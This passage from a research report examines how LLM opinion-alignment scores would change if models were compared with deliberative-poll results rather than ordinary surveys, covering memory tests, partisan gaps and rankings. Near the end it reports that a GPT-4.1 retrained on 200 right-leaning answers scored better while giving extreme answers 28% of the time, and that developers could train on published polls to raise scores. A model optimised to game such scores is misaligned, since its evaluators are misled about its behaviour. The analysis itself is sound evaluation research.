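Organisers publish the results of deliberative polls, so the training data may well include them. Press reports and summaries tend to emphasise participants' views after deliberation, so memory would probably move a model's answers towards those views.

Jang and colleagues checked whether memory affected their Shin-Kori simulation. All six models had learned that the panel chose to resume construction, so the researchers repeated the simulation with a fictional plant name. The table shows the percentage of agents in favour of resuming, among those that took a side.

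| | First survey, real name | First survey, fictional name | After discussion, real name | After discussion, fictional name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean panel | 57.0 | – | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 42.8 | 44.2 | 37.3 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 43.2 | 45.0 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 27.7 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 14.5 | 30.6 | 30.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.1 | 36.9 | 20.3 |
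| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 90.4 | 43.0 | 43.2 |

After the discussion, the fictional name brought no model more than 2 points closer to the panel, and it moved three of them 7 to 26 points further away. Memory therefore doesn't explain why the simulation failed.

Memory might, however, help a model match the panel. In the first survey, using the real name instead of the fictional one raised support for resuming in five of the six models, by 4 to 26 points, and brought three models 14 to 17 points closer to the panel. If one of those three had matched the panel, we couldn't have ruled out that it was drawing on what it remembered.

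The test shows that the name matters but not why, because the fictional name might have removed more than the memory of the poll. A model may also know how much of the real reactors had already been built, or that Korea went on to finish them, and either fact could make resuming construction seem more sensible.

Most deliberative polls can't be disguised, because giving the federal minimum wage a fictional name, for example, would change the question. Researchers could instead ask a model for the published averages, question by question. A model could easily name the side that won in Korea, but if it could also report that support for the child bonds fell from 5.1 to 2.5, its training data clearly included the detailed results. Failure to reproduce the averages would be weaker evidence that the data didn't include them, because training can affect a model's answers even when the model can't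 recite the results.

The cleanest way to rule out memory is to use polls held after the model's training data ends. Miyazaki and Hall did something similar in the follow-up to the Japanese experiment that ran without web search. They listed the models' cutoff dates and checked that they came before the election. The exception was Grok 4.20, which had no published cutoff and came out in the same month as the election, so they couldn't be sure what its training data covered.

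When a model's training cutoff date is missing, researchers can still make sure it hasn't memorised a deliberative poll's results by questioning it before those results exist. They can put the questionnaire to the model once organisers have fixed it, and store the answers before participants take the final survey. The questions would also need to be fairly new, because another poll on the minimum wage may produce the same shift as the one in Dallas, which a model could remember.

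New polls are expensive, and each often covers only one subject. If most of the shifts in a new poll go in the same direction, as they did on immigration in Dallas, researchers can use it to rule out memory but will learn little about lean. They would probably need several new polls on different subjects to run both tests on the same data.

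## How a deliberated reference would change alignment scores

Most published alignment scores compare a model with an ordinary survey, so the model loses points for differing from opinions that people may not have thought about much. If researchers used people's answers after deliberation instead, a model's overall score would usually change by a few hundredths. The gap between its scores for Democrats and Republicans is often small, so it could disappear or double.

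Deliberative polls have asked few, if any, of the questions behind the published alignment scores, so those scores can't be recalculated directly. But the opinion shifts in past deliberative polls give a fair idea of how much the scores could change.

### What researchers conclude from alignment scores

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) reports a typical set of alignment scores for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have replaced. It used 1,506 Pew survey questions and took the probability that the model gave each option as the model's distribution of answers. GPT-4.1 scored 0.688 against all respondents, 0.709 against Democrats and 0.662 against Republicans.

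Researchers treat an overall score like 0.688 as a measure of how well a model represents the public, and a difference between parties, here 0.047, as evidence that the model leans left. They also rank models by their scores. Graham and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on small sets of answers about economics or music, and the eight retrained versions scored from 0.644 to 0.708 overall.

### Overall closeness to the public

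Switching from one survey to the other can change a question's score by at most the distance between the two surveys divided by the length of the scale. If the surveys are 0.5 points apart on a scale from 0 to 10, the score can change by at most 0.05. Half a point seems a reasonable guess at the distance for an ordinary proposal. In Manchester the average participant moved 3% to 6% of the scale on most of the policy indices, and at Europolis support for immigration rose by 0.3 points.

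The limit is higher where opinion changed dramatically:

| | Distance between the surveys | Most that a score can change |
|---|---|---|
| Korean reactors (share in favour) | 2.2 percentage points | 0.022 |
| Wealth tax, Dallas | 0.4 points | 0.04 |
| Trans-Pacific Partnership, Dallas | 1.7 points | 0.17 |
| Child bonds, Dallas | 2.6 points | 0.26 |

For the Dallas proposals, the distances are the shifts in the average, so the true distances and limits may be somewhat larger.

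A limit of 0.05 is small compared with the distance between most models and the public. GPT-4.1's overall score is 0.312 short of a perfect match, about six times that limit. The default answers that Jang and colleagues collected from GPT-6-sol are 0.41 short. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) reports higher scores, from 0.765 to 0.875, for three open models told to answer as typical members of 66 countries and regions. For the best of these, 0.05 would be a large part of the remaining distance from a perfect match.

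Over a whole questionnaire, the score will usually change by less than the limit because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. On eleven Dallas proposals, including the three above, average opinion moved by 0.4 to 2.6 points, to the left on six and to the right on five. If we compare averages, a model 2 points to the left of the original public on all eleven scores 0.80. After deliberation, the model is 1.8 points from the public on average, so it scores 0.82. The average shift was 1.3 points, so the limit on the change was 0.13.

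Narrower disagreement after deliberation would raise alignment scores only slightly. In the polls that Hewitt and colleagues used, the standard deviation of ratings fell by 0.13 points. If ratings follow a bell curve, people's average distance from the middle is about 0.8 standard deviations. A model that always gave the middle answer would therefore be about 0.1 points closer to people on average, and its score would rise by 0.01.

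#### Other choices that matter as much

The way researchers measure a model's answers can matter more than the choice of survey. Liu, Kaneko and Chu recorded the probability of each option, which determines what the model actually answers, and also asked the model to state what percentage of the group would choose each option. The stated percentages scored 0.06 to 0.11 higher than the probabilities.

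Deliberation could move these two scores in opposite directions even if the model stayed the same. The stated percentages were flatter than real public opinion, while the option probabilities were much more concentrated. If people's answers converged, the stated percentages would tend to fit worse and the option probabilities better.

A model's answers can be distributed like a population's without the two sharing opinions. Liu, Kaneko and Chu ranked the 66 countries and regions by closeness to the stated percentages of one model, OLMo-3.1-32B, and Mongolia came second. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) links low scores for countries such as Egypt and Myanmar to their limited presence in English-language training text, but Mongolia ranked high even though OLMo had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, which puts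 them close to a model whose percentages are flat. Liu, Kaneko and Chu don't rule out that the model actually agrees with Mongolians.

The limit of 0.05 also depends on using a distance that accounts for the order of the options. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared models with Asian publics using two measures that ignore order, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance. If everyone moved from 3 to 4, the Wasserstein distance between the surveys would be a tenth of its maximum, but both of these measures would be at their maximum. Switching surveys could then move a model's score from one end of the scale to the other.

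### Closeness to one party

Suppose a model rates a proposal at 8, while Democrats average 7 and Republicans 3. After deliberating, Democrats average 6.8 and Republicans 4.

| | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Model's distance from Democrats | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Model's distance from Republicans | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Excess distance from Republicans | 4.0 | 2.8 |

By this measure the model is 30% less partisan, though it gave the same answer both times. A model that answers 5 starts 2 points from each party, so it looks balanced. After deliberation it is 1.8 points from Democrats and 1 point from Republicans, so it seems to lean right.

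The excess can also shrink while the model gets further from both parties, so reporting only the excess would hide that change. In Dallas, both parties' ratings of the child bonds fell. For a model that rates the bonds at 8, the distance from Democrats rises from 1.2 to 4.5 and the distance from Republicans rises from 5.3 to 6.7, so the excess distance from Republicans falls from 4.1 to 2.2.

A model's alignment scores for the two parties often differ by so little that the choice of survey matters. If each party's answers moved by half a point on a 0–10 scale, each score could change by 0.05 and the difference between them by 0.10, about twice GPT-4.1's difference of 0.047. In the polls that Hewitt and colleagues used, the partisan gap shrank by 0.31 points on average. For a model to the left of both parties on every question, that would reduce the difference in scores by about 0.03. GPT-4.1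 is surely not to the left of both parties on every Pew question, so we can't just subtract 0.03 from its difference.

Neither survey gives the true amount of bias. In the first example, a Republican who uses the model today is 5 points from it, even if she would be only 4 points away after a weekend of deliberation in Dallas. The distance after deliberation is more useful for working out why Republicans and the model differ. If the excess nearly disappears, much of it may have come from information or arguments that Republicans hadn't encountered. If it remains, the disagreement is probably about values, or else the model has a lean that deliberation doesn't support.

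### Rankings of models

Two models can swap places only if their scores differ by less than twice the limit, which is 0.10 in the typical case. All eight retrained versions of GPT-4.1 score within 0.064 of one another, so a deliberated reference could in principle put them in any order.

In practice, rankings would probably change less than this. Two models can swap places when opinion moves towards one and away from the other. If the public moves from 5 to 5.6, a model at 7 goes from 2 points away to 1.4, and a model at 3.2 goes from 1.8 to 2.4. But if both models are above 5.6, the difference between their distances stays the same. Since most current models lean the same way politically, their scores would often rise or fall together.

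The method of reading off answers may again matter more than the choice of survey. Of the three models that Liu, Kaneko and Chu tested on the 66 countries and regions, Qwen2.5-72B scored lowest when they used option probabilities and highest when they used stated percentages. Shankar and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment scores flipped entirely with the prompt format and the choice of questions. There is little point in arguing about which survey to rank models by until the ranking is stable against either one.

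### When a model is "ahead of the public"

A model that already holds the opinions people would reach if they thought about the issue can sometimes explain a small shortfall in the score, but not a large one. If its answers matched the deliberators' exactly, it would be as far from the survey taken before deliberation as the deliberators were. With the two surveys 0.5 points apart, it would still score 0.95 against the first. A score of 0.69 needs some other explanation, such as a political lean or a tendency to give one answer where people give many.

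Here are two invented models and three real proposals from Dallas:

| | Public before | Public after | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 5.7 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 10 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 10 |
| Reduce the number of refugees | 5.0 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 0 |

In a comparison of averages, Model A scores 0.86 against the survey taken before deliberation and 0.98 against the one taken after. Model B scores 0.56 and 0.62. Both models score higher against the deliberators' answers. The public's first answers score 0.84 against those same answers, so only Model A could fairly be called ahead of the public, and Model B is a worse guide to considered opinion than an ordinary poll.

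Researchers could call a real model ahead of public opinion only if they asked the same questions in a deliberative poll of the same public and the model passed the tests for lean, education and memory.

A poll on a single subject usually isn't enough for the lean test. In the 2021 climate poll, almost all the significant shifts were towards doing more about climate change, so any model that favours strong climate action would appear to lean towards the public's views after deliberation, whatever the reason.

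"Ahead" also suggests that the public will catch up. Post-deliberation answers don't forecast public opinion, so the word is misleading even for Model A. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared models with public opinion at different times and found that they matched contemporary opinion best. This is some evidence that models don't lag behind the public, but only later surveys could show that they were ahead of it in time.

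### Should considered opinion be the standard?

Researchers who score a model against an ordinary survey judge it as a delegate, a term Fulay and colleagues borrow from political theory. A delegate is a representative who votes as constituents would, while a trustee votes according to their own judgement of what is best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment".

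Post-deliberation opinion falls between the two. Like a trustee's judgement, it can differ from what people currently want, but it is still the citizens' own. Fulay and colleagues mention a related idea from AI theory, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "extrapolated volition", the values people would hold if they were better informed and more rational and had more time to deliberate. Nobody can measure those values, and a deliberative poll is only a modest approximation of them.

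The argument for using those answers as the standard has four premises:

1. Considered opinions have more authority than unconsidered ones.
2. The second survey captures considered opinions.
3. Those opinions hold for people who didn't take part.
4. A model's own answers should match them.

#### Whether considered opinions have more authority

People answering an ordinary poll may not know how a policy would affect anyone else. In a 2021 Stanford article, Larry Diamond, who helped write up the Dallas poll, describes conservative professionals talking with homeless people, and people on low incomes talking with corporate executives. Attitudes shifted as participants learned what a proposal would mean for others. An opinion formed this way seems a better guide to what someone wants than a first reaction.

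A defender of the delegate can reply that citizens don't have to study before their opinions count. Every adult has one vote, and a government that replaced an election result with what voters *would* have chosen after a good briefing would take away some of their say. Not everyone shares the ideal behind deliberative polling, either. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method comes from Western liberal democratic traditions, and that communitarian or Confucian traditions may differ on which influences are desirable.

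Every opinion should count equally in a vote, but that principle is about who gets to decide, and an alignment score is not a decision. Researchers can accept the principle and still think some answers are better evidence of what people want, though how much better probably depends on the issue. A weekend of deliberation can add a lot to people's opinions of a trade agreement they had hardly thought about, and perhaps much less to their opinions on abortion.

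#### Whether the second survey captures them

One objection to deliberation is that confident people may dominate the discussion. Critics such as the philosopher Iris Marion Young have argued that deliberation rewards a formal, general way of speaking that comes more easily to privileged people. An online deliberative poll of young Americans in May 2021 partly supports the objection, since men spoke about 34% longer than women on the first day and 54% longer on the second.

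Talking more didn't give socially advantaged members much more influence. In the same poll, groups moved towards these members' earlier opinions in 48% to 58% of cases, depending on how one defines advantage, compared with about 50% expected by chance. This fits the results of *Deliberative Distortions?* across 21 polls. The confidential final questionnaire probably limits such influence, since nobody has to disagree with a forceful speaker in public. But these comparisons can't detect an influence that affects every group equally, such as a slanted briefing booklet.

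A bigger problem seems to be that changes in opinion may not last. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a teaching page about the Dallas poll, includes a discussion question about why participants "ultimately went back to their old views". People forget much of what they learn, and the participants went home to the same news and friends, so going back doesn't prove that their considered opinions were mistaken, but it does make those opinions harder to call settled. A follow-up survey months later would show which changes lasted, and researchers could give more weight to the questions where they did.

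#### Whether they hold for people who weren't there

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont asks what deliberative polls mean for people who don't take part. If participants change their minds, much of the wider public will disagree with them and may not feel represented by the result. Nonparticipants haven't heard the arguments, so they have no obvious reason to defer to the participants.

Fishkin answers that the participants are a random sample, so their views represent what the whole public would think under the same conditions. This works as a statistical claim if the sample is good and another sample would have moved in much the same way, which Kroner Dale and colleagues say they have to assume. But it doesn't answer Lafont's point about deference, because people can know what they would have thought without having been persuaded of it.

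The inference also applies to averages, not to individuals. After deliberating, 22% of the Dallas participants still wanted to admit fewer refugees, so a chatbot has no basis for telling a user who wants this that deliberation would have changed her mind. Post-deliberation answers are therefore a reasonable reference for comparing a model's position with a public's, but a poor one for a model that acts for an individual.

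#### Whether a model should match them

Even if the other premises are true, whether a model's answers should match the deliberators' depends on what the model is for. A researcher who wants to test a questionnaire on simulated respondents needs the public's current opinions, including the ill-informed ones. Someone who wants a balanced explanation of the minimum wage may not want the model to take a position.

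The match seems most relevant when a model acts as a trustee. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, 59% of the invented Americans supported more immigration when the models predicted their votes, and 92% did when the models judged their long-term interests. A deliberative poll on the same question could test whether real citizens would endorse the higher figure on reflection, which the experiment could not show. The poll would therefore be a useful outside check on the model's judgment.

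Checking how well a model would serve as a trustee doesn't establish that it should be used as one. Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves and shouldn't be automated, however good the results. They would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions, but they accept that models could help people find information and hold leaders to account. On this view, a model couldn't replace the deliberators even if it predicted their answers perfectly.

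Training models to match the polls would be worse than just measuring the match, and Hewitt and colleagues advise against it even for their own benchmark. Their standard concerns how models influence users, and they don't go as far as requiring models to hold the deliberators' opinions. They would like developers to publish the benchmark's results alongside other tests, including whether models increase belief in true information and represent different viewpoints fairly.

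Alignment scores would work badly as a target, as the retrained versions of GPT-4.1 show. Training on 200 right-leaning economics answers cut the difference between the party scores from 0.047 to 0.008 and raised the overall score from 0.688 to 0.708. Judged by these numbers alone, the model had improved. But when Graham and colleagues asked the retrained model open questions, such as what it thought about immigrants or Jewish people, a grader model rated 28% of its answers extreme, compared with none of the original model's. Using deliberated answers as the reference wouldn't prevent this, and a developer could also raise the score by training the model on the published poll results.

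The case for considered opinion is therefore good enough to justify using it as a second reference, at least on issues people haven't thought about much, but not to justify discarding the first.

### Reporting both scores

Researchers who have a deliberative poll should report a model's score against each survey, along with the score that the public's own first answers get against the second. Here is how an invented model might look on a poll whose surveys are 0.5 points apart:

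| | Score against first survey | Score against second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Public before deliberation | 1 | 0.95 |

In the bottom row, ordinary citizens who haven't deliberated are much closer to the deliberators than the model is. With only the top row, a reader might wrongly conclude that the model resembles people who have deliberated.

The score against the first survey is for judging whether a model can stand in for survey respondents, or how far its answers are from what its users currently think. The score against the second is for judging whether its positions resemble the ones people reach after hearing the other side. A model that does well on the first and clearly worse on the second is repeating current opinion, including the views people give up when they look into the issue. A model with the opposite pattern may have something in common with deliberators,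 and the tests for lean, education and memory are worth running to find out.

Researchers should report the model's distance from Democrats and from Republicans in the surveys taken before and after deliberation, because the difference between the two distances can shrink even when both grow.
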